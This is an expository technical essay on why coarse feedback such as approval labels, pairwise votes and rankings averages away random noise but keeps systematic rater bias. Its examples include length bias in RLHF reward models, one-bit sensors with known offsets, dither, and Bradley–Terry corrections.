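# Why coarse feedback such as binary labels and rankings preserves systematic bias

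## Random noise, systematic bias and three ways of coarsening a judgement

Coarse feedback records a judgement only as a category or an order, such as a thumbs-up, a pass mark, the winner of a pair or a place in a ranking. The rater may have held a fairly exact opinion, but the record keeps only a small part of it. There are good reasons to collect judgements this way. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may still be confident about which of two answers is better. Developers of language models, the systems behind chat assistants, use yes-or-no labels and pairwise votes both to train the models and to grade them.

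Even when each label is coarse, combining many of them reduces random error, because mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. If raters share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, their errors don't cancel out, and collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the biased judgement.

### One judgement, taken apart

Suppose that a rater's impression of an answer is a number, $j$, even if nobody writes it down. It has three parts:

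$$j = s + b + e$$

The true score $s$ is what the person collecting the feedback wants to measure, such as the quality of the answer. The systematic bias $b$ is error that pushes judgements in the same direction under the same conditions. The random noise $e$ is error that varies independently between judgements and doesn't tend to push them in either direction. It can come from a moment's inattention, a passing mood or a slip of the finger.

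The distinction between random noise and systematic bias comes from the science of measurement. JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of metrology, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement. It defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably, and notes that the expected value of this component is generally assumed to be zero. The distinction depends on how the error behaves across repeated measurements, not on its size or whether anyone knows its cause.

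A systematic bias is a constant offset if it has the same size for every item, as when a lenient examiner gives everybody two extra marks. It is a feature-linked bias if it depends on some property of the item, as when an examiner gives extra marks for neat handwriting. The difference matters when items are compared, because a constant offset leaves their order unchanged but a feature-linked bias can change it.

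The record rarely contains $j$ itself. A threshold turns it into a yes if it exceeds some level $t$ and a no otherwise, so large changes below $t$ can go unrecorded. Zhao imagines a model whose probability for the correct option rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question of a test while its accuracy stays at zero, because a wrong option remains slightly more probable throughout. A comparison of two items records only which impression was larger. An average preserves a size, but it merges many judgements into one number, so nobody can tell from it whether all the raters leaned a little or a few of them leaned a lot. These operations can also be combined. A win rate is an average of comparisons, and an approval rate is an average of thresholded labels.

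### What repetition removes

The arithmetic is shortest for the average. Let $n$ raters judge the same answer, with the same bias and with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Their mean $\bar{j}$ misses the true score by $b$ plus the mean of the $n$ noise terms. Squaring that miss and taking its expected value gives the mean squared error:

$$E[(\bar{j} - s)^2] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

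The cross term drops out because the noise has an expected value of zero. The mean squared error is therefore squared bias plus variance, and only the variance shrinks as the number of judgements $n$ grows. With a bias of 0.7 and a noise variance of 4, a single judgement has a mean squared error of 4.49, of which the bias accounts for about a tenth. Averaging a hundred judgements reduces the error to 0.53, and averaging ten thousand reduces it to 0.4904. Of that, 0.49 is squared bias, so further judgements can reduce the error by at most 0.0004.

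The formula assumes independence, but raters who share an employer, a rulebook and a shift may not be independent. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) examine this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's preferences. They hypothesize that raters who work under distressing conditions come to prefer different answers. If 1,000 raters fall into groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements inside a group, the variance shrinks only as far as it would with about 48 independent raters. (The 0.1 is illustrative; they say nobody has measured the correlation directly.) Correlated noise therefore reduces the effective $n$ but does not change $b$.

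A bias can skew the pooled result even if only some raters share it. In the same model, if a fifth of the votes come from raters who are 15 percentage points too likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the pooled rate is 3 points too high at every sample size.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

To get numbers out of comparisons one has to assume something about the shape of the noise. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, start from almost the same picture of a judgement. Each rater has a private term for each answer, adds it to the answer's true score and picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two private terms follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian, the probability that A beats B is

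$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams. In this model, the difference between A's and B's scores equals the log-odds that A beats B, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Gaussian differences give the closely related Thurstone model of 1927.

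Sun and colleagues call the private term a "bias", but it is random noise, because they draw the difference between two such terms afresh each time from a distribution centred on zero. A systematic bias moves the centre of that distribution. The exponent then contains $(s_A + b_A) - (s_B + b_B)$ instead of $s_A - s_B$, and the votes carry information only about that biased difference.

In the training of language models a typical answer takes part in a single comparison, as Sun and colleagues note, so there is no hope of estimating each answer's score from its own record. Developers instead train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score $r$. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

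$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

that is, minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to the vote that the rater actually cast. Since the network must also score answers that no rater has seen, it has to rely on features that answers share. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which applies this loss to a public set of preference data, describes a reward model that learns to exploit surface cues because those cues really do predict the chosen answer in the data. For a reward model, then, the condition that recurs is a feature and seldom a particular answer. A bias towards length gets its repetitions from thousands of different pairs.

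The reward model then guides the training of the policy, which is the language model seen as a distribution over answers. The policy generates answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, with a penalty for drifting from the starting version. Zhao derives that, ideally, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Actual training only approximates this.

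Real preferences do not always fit the Bradley–Terry model. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists this among the ways the model fails, together with raters whose tastes differ, and cites a proof that pairwise votes alone are not enough to determine how those tastes are distributed. These defects are separate from systematic bias, which remains even when the model describes the noise exactly.

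### Two answers and a length bonus

Suppose answer A has a true score of 1.0 and answer B has a true score of 0.6. A is better by 0.4, so the formula gives it 60% of the votes. Now suppose B is longer, and raters unwittingly add 0.7 to its score because of its length. Their impressions then centre on 1.0 for A and 1.3 for B, so the gap becomes −0.3 and A wins only 43% of the votes.

The size of the bonus is invented, but published findings support its direction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that longer answers are over-represented among those that raters choose. In real data, part of the extra length is extra substance, which belongs to the true score. Separating that substance from the bias is hard, so the example assumes a split.

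After 100 votes, the standard error of A's share is about five percentage points, so A, the better answer, will occasionally come out ahead by luck. After ten thousand votes, the standard error is half a point and A's expected share is about fifteen standard errors below 50%, so A has almost no chance of coming out ahead.

Fitting a score to the votes does not remove the bias. The average loss is lowest when the score gap equals the observed log-odds of −0.3, which ten thousand votes determine to within about 0.02. The loss per vote averages 0.682 at that gap and 0.743 at the true gap of +0.4, so training would move a reward model away from the true gap even if it started there.

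The policy amplifies the effect of the bias. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the two answers are equally probable at the start, the ideal policy under the true scores would produce A about 55 times as often as B. Under the biased scores, it produces B about 20 times as often as A, although the raters favoured B by only 57 to 43.

Smaller biases have the same kind of effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compute that a shift in the votes from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the fitted gap, which at the same $\beta$ multiplies the odds between the two answers by 3.3. They call their figures illustrations, and no one has measured how large the effect is in any deployed system.

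### A constant offset and a feature-linked bias

Suppose next that the raters are generous and add 2 to every score. A now scores 3.0 and B, with its length bonus, scores 3.3. The gap is still −0.3, so A still wins 43% of the votes. Zhao proves that adding any amount to the scores of all the answers to a prompt, even a different amount for each prompt, leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot show how good an answer is in absolute terms. Two dreadful answers with scores of −5.0 and −5.4 would draw the same votes as an unbiased comparison of A and B.

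A fixed threshold lacks this immunity. If raters mark an answer as acceptable when their impression of it exceeds 1.5, and the noise in a single impression has the same logistic shape as before, the rates are as follows.

| Biases present | A beats B | A marked acceptable | B marked acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 38% | 29% |
| Length bonus of 0.7 for B | 43% | 38% | 45% |
| Offset of 2 for both | 60% | 82% | 75% |
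| Bonus and offset | 43% | 82% | 86% |

The offset raises every approval rate by more than forty points but does not change any win rate. It affects the labels exactly as a lower threshold would, since $s + 2$ exceeds 1.5 exactly when $s$ exceeds −0.5, so we cannot tell from the labels whether raters are generous or have low standards. An average of numerical ratings would also include the whole offset, but the offset would cancel in the difference between two such averages.

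The length bonus, however, affects both the comparison and the label for B. A comparison subtracts one answer's bias from the other's, so only the bias they share cancels. If raters add 0.2 for every hundred words, the bonus cancels between two answers of equal length, but an answer that is 350 words longer keeps an advantage of 0.7. An organisation that switches from approval labels to pairwise votes therefore removes the effect of leniency but not the raters' preference for longer answers.

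Without noise, a bonus of 0.3 for B would not change any vote, because A would still lead by 0.1 and win every time, whereas a bonus of 0.5 would reverse every vote. With noise, a bonus of 0.3 lowers A's share of the votes from 60% to about 52%. Because noise makes the votes vary, their rate of disagreement carries some information about the size of the gap between A and B that no single vote contains.

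### Why more votes cannot tell bias from signal

Ten thousand votes at 43% are also what we would see if B really were the better answer by 0.3 and the raters had no bias. The votes depend only on the sum of the true score and the bias, so no amount of such data can separate the two. Repetition separates noise from signal because noise changes between repeats and the signal does not. A systematic bias also stays the same between repeats, so repetition preserves it along with the signal.

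A simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) includes both random noise and systematic bias. Each item is a list of 20 random numbers, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them. The simulated annotators add Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, to the difference between two rewards before they choose. A teacher model also supplies labels. It has no noise, but its weights are off by an amount $\mu$ in a random direction, so its error is purely a feature-linked bias. The stated distributions imply that the noise reverses about 2.5% of the annotators' labels, and that a teacher with $\mu = 0.5$ typically gets about 3.5% wrong. If a hundred annotators label each pair, the majority is wrong on only about three pairs in a thousand. Querying the teacher a hundred times gives the same label each time, so its error rate does not fall.

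In metrology, JCGM defines random error relative to the average of an infinite number of repeated measurements, which anyone can approach by repeating the measurement. It defines systematic error relative to a true value, a measurement standard or an agreed conventional value, none of which the repeats themselves supply. JCGM notes that someone who learns the size of the bias from such a source can correct for it. With coarse feedback, this works only if the record still contains enough information to subtract the bias.

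## A one-bit sensor with a known offset

A one-bit sensor is about the simplest case for testing whether someone who knows the size of a bias can remove it from a coarse record. Suppose a water tank contains a thermometer with no display, only a lamp that lights when the reading exceeds 20 °C. A technician has compared it with a reliable thermometer and knows that it always reads 1.5 degrees too high. In the previous section's notation, the threshold $t$ is 20, the constant offset $b$ is 1.5, and the true score $s$ is the water temperature, which is 19.5 degrees but unknown to the technician.

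### Without noise, only a bound

If the readings have no noise, the lamp lights exactly when $s + b > t$. The reading is 21.0, so the lamp is on, and the technician can conclude that $s > t - b = 18.5$. If she hadn't known about the offset, she would have wrongly concluded that the water was above 20 degrees. Knowing the offset corrects this mistake, but it only moves the bound, since water at 18.6 degrees and water at 80 degrees would both light the lamp.

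Checking the lamp repeatedly doesn't help, because the same water gives the same reading and the same light. If the technician could see the reading itself, one look would be enough to correct for the offset, since $21.0 - 1.5 = 19.5$.

The fixed threshold is a bigger problem than the single bit. If the technician could adjust the thermometer's threshold, she could find the reading by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Ten reports would narrow a 100-degree range to about a tenth of a degree, and she could then subtract the offset as usual. But someone who receives a finished record of yes-or-no answers can't adjust the threshold.

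### With noise, a share that can be inverted

Now give each reading independent Gaussian noise $e$ with a mean of zero and a known standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 degrees. The readings scatter around 21.0, and some of them fall below 20, so the lamp is sometimes dark. The probability $p$ of a yes report is

$$p = P(s + b + e > t) = P(e > t - s - b)$$

Dividing by $\sigma$ turns the noise into a standard normal variable. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that such a variable lies below $z$. Because the normal curve is symmetric, the probability of exceeding $-z$ is also $\Phi(z)$, which gives

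$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{s + b - t}{\sigma}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ rises steadily from 0 to 1, so each value of $p$ strictly between them belongs to exactly one value of $z$, and we can undo it with the inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p) = \frac{s + b - t}{\sigma}$$

Solving for the true score gives the correction:

$$s = t - b + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

In the example, the lamp lights in 69.1% of reports. The inverse normal of 0.691 is 0.5, so the formula gives $20 - 1.5 + 2 \times 0.5 = 19.5$ degrees, the true temperature. The technician has only the observed share $\hat{p}$, which approaches $p$ as reports accumulate. Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, use the same inversion as their simplest estimator and show that it converges to the right value. They count the reports below the threshold, which flips a sign, and their model has no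 offset. A known offset only shifts the mean that their method estimates, so the technician can subtract it at the end.

Noise helps because it makes the share of reports with the lamp lit change gradually with temperature. Without noise, the lamp lights every time at both 19.5 and 20.5 degrees. With noise, it lights in 69% of reports at 19.5 degrees and 84% at 20.5 degrees. Noise had the same effect on the votes in the previous section, where the rate of disagreement depended on the gap between two answers.

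The noise does not have to be Gaussian. Baraniuk, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals*, point out that thresholding a quantity with Gaussian noise is the same as probit regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and that logistic noise gives logistic regression. The earlier acceptability labels had logistic noise, so the log-odds replace $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In that example, generous raters added 2 to every score and marked answer A as acceptable 82% of the time at a threshold of 1.5. The log-odds of 82% are about 1.5, so the threshold minus the leniency plus the log-odds is $1.5 - 2 + 1.5 = 1.0$, which is A's true score. We can therefore remove leniency of a known size from approval labels if we also know the threshold and the noise.

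The formula provides no check on the offset used in it. If the technician forgets the offset, her estimate settles at 21.0 degrees, and if she believes it is 1.2 instead of 1.5, the estimate settles at 19.8.

### What the correction costs

The observed share of $n$ reports has variance $p(1-p)/n$. To find the variance of the corrected temperature, we can use the delta method, which treats a curve as a straight line over the small range in which an estimate varies. A small error in the share then becomes an error in the temperature equal to itself times the slope of the inversion formula. The slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ at $p$ is $1/\varphi(z)$, where $z = \Phi^{-1}(p)$ and $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. Squaring the slope and multiplying by the variance of the share gives

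$$\text{Var}(\hat{s}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{\varphi(z)^2}$$

An average of $n$ raw readings, minus the offset, has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the second factor is the number of one-bit reports needed to match the precision of one raw reading. It depends only on $z$, the distance in standard deviations between the shifted value $s + b$ and the threshold.

| Distance of $s + b$ from the threshold | Share of yes reports (value above threshold) | Reports that replace one raw reading | Reports for a standard error of $\sigma/10$ | Chance that 100 reports are all alike |
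|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.57 | 157 | negligible |
| 1 standard deviation | 84.1% | 2.28 | 228 | negligible |
| 2 standard deviations | 97.7% | 7.63 | 763 | 10% |
| 3 standard deviations | 99.87% | 68.6 | about 6,860 | 87% |

When the true value is at the threshold, one-bit reports require only $\pi/2$ times as many readings as full measurements for the same precision. Kipnis and Duchi (2017) prove in *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* that for Gaussian noise, no method that keeps one bit per reading can do better in the long run, even if each bit may depend on all the earlier ones. The number of readings needed rises steeply as the true value moves away from the threshold, because nearly all the reports agree and the estimate depends on a few exceptions. At three standard deviations, a thousand reports contain on average 1.35 dark lamps, and the estimate changes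 noticeably depending on whether there are one or two.

The size of a known offset therefore matters for the lamp's reports, though not for raw readings. To reach a standard error of a tenth of a degree, the technician needs 400 raw readings whether she then subtracts 1.5 degrees or 10.5. If the lamp reports once a second, an offset of 1.5 degrees puts the shifted value half a standard deviation above the threshold, and she needs 688 reports, which take under twelve minutes. An offset of 6.5 degrees puts it three standard deviations above, and the same accuracy takes nearly eight hours. With 8.5 degrees it takes eight days, and with 10.5 degrees about twenty months. The formula still works at all these offsets, since the share of yes reports always stays slightly below one, but the larger offsets take too long to correct in practice.

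Large offsets are not always harmful, because the harm depends on where the shifted value ends up. If the water were at 13.5 degrees, an offset of 6.5 would put the shifted value exactly at the threshold, where the one-bit sensor works best.

Small mistakes about the shape of the noise also matter more far from the threshold. Suppose the technician assumes Gaussian noise but the noise is logistic, with the same standard deviation of 2 degrees. Her estimate is off by about 0.1 degrees at a yes share of 69.1% and by about 1.3 degrees at 99.87%, because the two curves differ most in their tails. More reports do not reduce this error. The figures for lost precision also assume Gaussian noise. For Laplace noise, whose curve has a sharp peak in the middle, the factor at the threshold is one half, so the one-bit reports are more informative there than the plain average of the raw readings. The best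 position for the threshold is not always the value itself. Kipnis and Duchi have to assume that it is, and they note that the assumption fails for uniform noise. *Optimal Asymmetric Binary Quantization for Estimation Under Symmetrically Distributed Noise* (2013) examines how the threshold's position changes the lowest variance that an unbiased estimator can reach under several symmetric noise distributions.

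Anyone who can still change the threshold can avoid needing most of the extra reports. The direct way is to raise the threshold by the known offset before collecting any reports. A lamp that lights at 26.5 degrees on a thermometer that reads 6.5 degrees too high behaves like an unbiased one with its threshold at 20, and it needs about 640 reports instead of 27,000. If nobody knows roughly where the value lies, one adjustment is enough. Kipnis and Duchi use a small first batch of reports to estimate the value roughly, move the threshold to that estimate, and collect the rest. They prove that this method reaches the best possible factor as the number of reports grows. In their simulation the first batch contains only $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ reports.

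Spreading the thresholds in advance is nearly as good. If half the reports use a threshold of 20 and half use 26, the factor is between about 3.1 and 3.7 for every shifted value in that range. With a single threshold at 20, it would reach 68.6 at the upper end. Kipnis and Duchi show that no fixed set of thresholds can match the adjusted threshold at more than a limited number of values, but spreading the thresholds does protect against a very bad guess.

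### Dither

When the readings have no noise of their own, an engineer can add some on purpose, a technique called dither. The engineer can either add random amounts to the reading before it reaches the threshold or vary the threshold itself, since adding 2 degrees to a reading has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 2. By one account, an early use dates from the Second World War, when the mechanical computers aboard bombers worked more accurately in flight than on the ground because the vibration kept sticky parts moving. Engineers later built small vibrating motors into them.

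Take the noiseless thermometer again, with a reading of 21.0, and add to each reading a random amount that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and 5 degrees. The lamp now lights whenever that amount exceeds −1, which happens in 60% of cases. For uniform dither of half-width $\lambda$ the inversion is a straight line:

$$s = t - b + \lambda(2p - 1)$$

With $\lambda = 5$ and $p = 0.6$, this gives $18.5 + 1 = 19.5$ degrees. The thermometer had no noise of its own, and the noise the technician added made the offset removable.

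If the shifted value lies more than 5 degrees from the threshold, dither of this size never carries a reading across it, and the technician can again only bound the temperature. Dither ten times as wide would cover a much larger range, but a given error in the share would then produce ten times the error in temperature, so she would need about a hundred times as many reports for the same precision.

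Dither has one advantage over natural noise. Chen, Mazumdar and Yuan (2026) stress in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* that the engineer designs it and can use its individual values when reconstructing the signal. Suppose that the technician writes down the amount $d$ added to each reading. A lit lamp then means that $s > t - b - d$, and a dark lamp means that $s \le t - b - d$. Each report still gives only an inequality, but the bounds now vary with $d$ and narrow the range of possible values of $s$ from both sides. After a thousand reports, the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound are about 0.02 degrees apart on average. If she keeps only the share of yes reports from the same thousand, the standard error is about 0.15 degrees.

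### Signals of which only signs remain

Research on one-bit compressed sensing studies the same loss when the signal is a long list of numbers, most of them zero or nearly so. Each measurement multiplies the numbers by known weights, usually random, adds up the products and records only whether the sum is positive or negative. The task is to reconstruct the list from these signs.

Such signs contain no information about the signal's size, because doubling every entry doubles every sum without changing its sign. The signals (3, 4) and (6, 8), for example, point in the same direction but have lengths of 5 and 10, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With weights of 0.5 and −1, the sums are −2.5 and −5, and both become a minus. No choice of weights gives the two signals different signs, so researchers in this field often assume a length of 1 and recover only the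 direction.

Knudson, Saab and Ward (2016), in *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation*, show that comparing the sums with a known threshold other than zero brings the length back. If the weights are independent standard normal numbers, the sums follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation equal to the signal's length. The share $q$ of sums below a threshold $\tau$ is then $\Phi(\tau/\text{length})$, so

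$$\text{length} = \frac{\tau}{\Phi^{-1}(q)}$$

With $\tau = 5$, about 84% of the sums for the signal of length 5 fall below the threshold, compared with about 69% for the signal of length 10. With $\tau = 0$, half the sums fall below it for both signals, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

The method of Knudson and colleagues requires the signal's length to lie between known bounds $r$ and $R$. To guarantee an error of at most $\delta$, it needs a number of measurements proportional to $R^4/(r^2\delta^2)$, so doubling $R$ multiplies that number by sixteen. As in the cost table, the reason is that a modest threshold is close to zero relative to a very long signal, so the share hardly moves away from one half.

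Another method uses random thresholds. Adding a known shift to a weighted sum is the same as appending an entry of 1 to the signal and using the shift as that entry's weight. The signs determine the direction of this longer signal, and knowing that its last entry is 1 then fixes its scale.

Dither also helps when the record is coarse but contains more than one bit. *Quantizing Heavy-tailed Data in Statistical Estimation* (Chen, Ng and Wang, 2022) gives an example in which the weights are all 1 or −1 and only the whole-number interval containing each sum is recorded. The signal (1.1, 0) produces sums of 1.1 or −1.1, and the signal (1.2, 0.1) produces sums of 1.1, 1.3, −1.1 or −1.3. For any given weights, both signals' sums fall in the same interval, either from 1 to 2 or from −2 to −1, so no number of measurements can distinguish the signals. Random dither would sometimes push only one of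 the two sums across an interval boundary.

Dither doesn't remove every ambiguity when the number of measurements is finite. Chen, Mazumdar and Yuan construct a nonzero signal that gives the same bits as the zero signal in all $m$ dithered measurements. For signals with many small entries, they show that the worst-case error falls no faster than $m^{-1/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes at least about eight times as many measurements. The error for a typical signal may be much smaller.

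If a signal has few nonzero entries, thresholds that adapt to earlier reports do far better than fixed ones. Each bit shows which side of a boundary the signal is on. Baraniuk and colleagues explain that when the boundaries are fixed in advance, fewer and fewer of them cut through the small region where the signal could still be. They instead place each new batch of boundaries around the current estimate, which is the many-dimensional version of turning the thermometer's dial. The error then falls exponentially with the number of measurements until it reaches the noise level.

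### Unknown spread and saturation

The correction fails if there is neither noise nor dither, since the share of yes reports is then always 0 or 1. It also fails if the spread of the noise is unknown. In the example, a yes share of 69.1% means 19.5 degrees if $\sigma$ is 2, but 19.0 degrees if $\sigma$ is 1 and 20.5 if it is 4. One share cannot determine two unknown numbers. *A Fundamental Limitation on Maximum Parameter Dimension for Accurate Estimation* (Zhang, Blum and colleagues, 2016) proves this for a Gaussian quantity with unknown mean and variance behind a one-bit sensor. For every combination of mean and variance, infinitely many others give the same probability of each report, and adding sensors of the same kind does not help tell them apart.

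The spread doesn't matter when exactly half the reports are yes, because $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is then zero and $s = t - b$. A technician with a dial can approach that threshold by raising it slightly after each yes and lowering it slightly after each no. Kipnis and Duchi show that, with suitably shrinking steps, the average of these thresholds converges to the middle of the readings without using $\sigma$. She then only has to subtract the offset.

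A second fixed threshold also solves the problem. Suppose another lamp lights at 22 degrees. With $\sigma = 2$ it is on in 30.9% of reports, and the inverse normals of the two shares are 0.5 and −0.5. The thresholds are 2 degrees apart and the inverse normals differ by 1, so one standard deviation is 2 degrees. Rásonyi (2016), in *On the identification of random variables from quantized observations*, proves more generally that coarse records can determine both the location and the spread of a distribution, under suitable assumptions. However, more thresholds would not reveal an unknown offset, because every share still depends on $s$ and $b$ only through their sum.

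Saturation occurs when all the reports are the same. The observed share is then 0 or 1, where the inverse normal is infinite, so the formula gives no usable estimate. This can happen even if the model is right and the technician knows the offset and spread exactly. With 100 reports, it happens about one time in ten when the shifted value is two standard deviations from the threshold, and nearly nine times in ten when it is three away.

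A saturated record still bounds the true value on one side. If all of 100 reports are yes, then with 95% confidence the true share of yes reports is at least 97.05%, which puts the shifted value at least 1.89 standard deviations above the threshold. For the thermometer with an offset of 1.5 degrees, this means the water is at least 22.3 degrees. Without noise, the same record would show only that it is at least 18.5 degrees. If 10,000 reports are all yes, the bound rises to 25.4 degrees, so a hundred times as much data raises it by about 3 degrees. Neither record gives an upper limit on the temperature.

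## A ranking in which the bonus for each item is known

The technician's lamp compared the water with a threshold she knew. A ranking compares each answer with other answers, whose true scores are also unknown, and the bias can differ between answers. Suppose raters judge four answers to the same prompt and add a bonus to each, perhaps for length or formatting. Suppose also that someone who wants to correct the ranking knows every bonus exactly but none of the true scores.

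| Answer | True score | Known bonus | Raters' impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| B | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Without noise, the raters rank the answers B, A, D, C, while the true order is A, B, C, D. If they had written down their impressions as numbers, subtracting the bonuses would recover all four scores. But the ranking contains only the order, so there is no obvious number to subtract a bonus of 0.6 from.

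One could turn the places into points, say 4, 3, 2 and 1, and subtract the bonuses from those. The corrected order is then B, A, C, D, which puts C and D in the right order but leaves A and B in the wrong one. If the places are half a point apart, the same subtraction gives the true order, and if they are two points apart, it changes nothing. The ranking contains no information about the spacing, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of spacing.

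### Conclusive and inconclusive wins

What the ranking does support is a set of inequalities. If answer X ranks above answer Y, then $s_X + b_X > s_Y + b_Y$, and moving the bonuses to one side gives

$$s_X - s_Y > b_Y - b_X$$

If Y's bonus is at least as large as X's, the right-hand side is at least zero, so X must be the better answer. The bias didn't help X win, so removing it can't reverse the ranking. If X has the larger bonus, the right-hand side is negative, and X may be better or may be worse by less than the difference between the bonuses.

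| Observed win | Winner's bonus minus loser's | Bound on the winner's true lead | Actual true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | −0.2 | more than 0.2 | 1.0 |
| A over D | −1.5 | more than 1.5 | 2.0 |
| B over D | −0.9 | more than 0.9 | 1.6 |
| B over A | +0.6 | more than −0.6 | −0.4 |
| B over C | +0.4 | more than −0.4 | 0.6 |
| D over C | +1.3 | more than −1.3 | −1.0 |

The first three wins are conclusive. The other three are not: B's win over C is correct and the other two are wrong, but the ranking gives no way to tell which is which. Of the 24 possible orders of the four answers, five fit both the ranking and the known bonuses. All five put A or B first, and none puts D above either of them. Showing the same four answers to more noiseless raters would produce the same ranking and leave the same five orders.

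Knowing which answer has the larger bonus is enough to tell whether a win is conclusive. If length is the only bias, someone who knows only that raters like length can still trust a shorter answer's win over a longer one. Wins between answers of equal length are also conclusive, which is why matched pairs are useful. The exact sizes of the bonuses matter only for the bounds, which don't show which answer is better even when those sizes are known.

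### Subtracting the bonus from the log-odds

Now let the raters judge each pair many times, with the logistic noise of the Bradley–Terry model. As with the lamp, noise makes the size of a gap visible in the share of votes. The log-odds that X beats Y are

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = (s_X - s_Y) + (b_X - b_Y)$$

and the second bracket is known, so we can subtract it. B beats A in 55% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.2. Subtracting B's extra bonus of 0.6 leaves −0.4, so A is better by 0.4. D beats C in 57% of votes, or 0.3 in log-odds, and subtracting 1.3 leaves −1.0. B beats C in 73%, or 1.0, and subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.6. All three inconclusive pairs now have the right winner and the right margin.

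With an extra bonus of 0.6, B would win 65% of its votes against an equally good answer instead of 50%, so winning only 55% is evidence that B is the worse answer.

With 400 votes on A and B, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.1, a quarter of the corrected gap. Large bonuses take more data to remove, as large offsets did for the lamp. If B's extra bonus were 5 instead of 0.6, B would win 99% of the votes, and reaching the same precision would take about 25 times as many votes.

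Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this contrast for tasks in which a system takes a sequence of actions. They ask which reward functions remain possible after unlimited comparisons between stretches of behaviour. Noiseless comparisons never determine the scale of the rewards, and in some tasks they determine little beyond the order of the rewards. Comparisons with logistic noise determine the rewards of all possible steps. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. Their theorem also assumes that the noise level is known, but in practice someone has to estimate it.

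### The problem of units

The subtraction worked because the bonuses and the scores were both in units of log-odds. In general, a lead of one point on some quality scale might produce more or less than one unit of log-odds, depending on how sharply raters distinguish good answers from bad. Writing $a$ for that sharpness, we have

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a\,[(s_X - s_Y) + (b_X - b_Y)]$$

The votes depend on $a$ only through its product with the bracket, so we can't use them to estimate the two separately, just as we couldn't use the lamp's reports to separate the temperature from an unknown spread. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every difference in quality, and the rate of correct labels for a pair falls from 90% to 75%. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry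 model with several weighted rewards and removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights to add up to one. This requirement is a convention about units, and any other convention would fit the votes equally well.

When we correct for a known bonus, the ambiguity about how much log-odds a quality point is worth can change which item comes out better. Suppose B's bonus is known to be 0.4 points larger than C's on a quality scale, and B's log-odds are 1.0 as before. If a point is worth 0.45 of log-odds, the extra bonus accounts for 0.18 of the 1.0, and B is better by 1.8 points. If a point is worth 2.70, the extra bonus accounts for 1.08, which is more than B's lead, and C is very slightly better.

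The two extremes come from an experiment on judging angles, not the quality of answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalyses a study in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap in each pair was known. Each step of true difference added between 0.45 and 2.70 to the log-odds of picking the closer bar, depending on the participant.

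Subtracting the bonus therefore requires knowing its size in log-odds, and "raters like length" gives only its sign. The sign is enough to identify the conclusive wins, but not to tell whether a hundred extra words add 0.02 or 2 to the log-odds. Knowing the bonus in points on a rating form would help only if somebody had also measured how those points translate into votes. If the bonus is known in log-odds, subtracting it leaves $a(s_X - s_Y)$, which has the right sign even if $a$ is unknown. This recovers the true order, but not the true margins in points.

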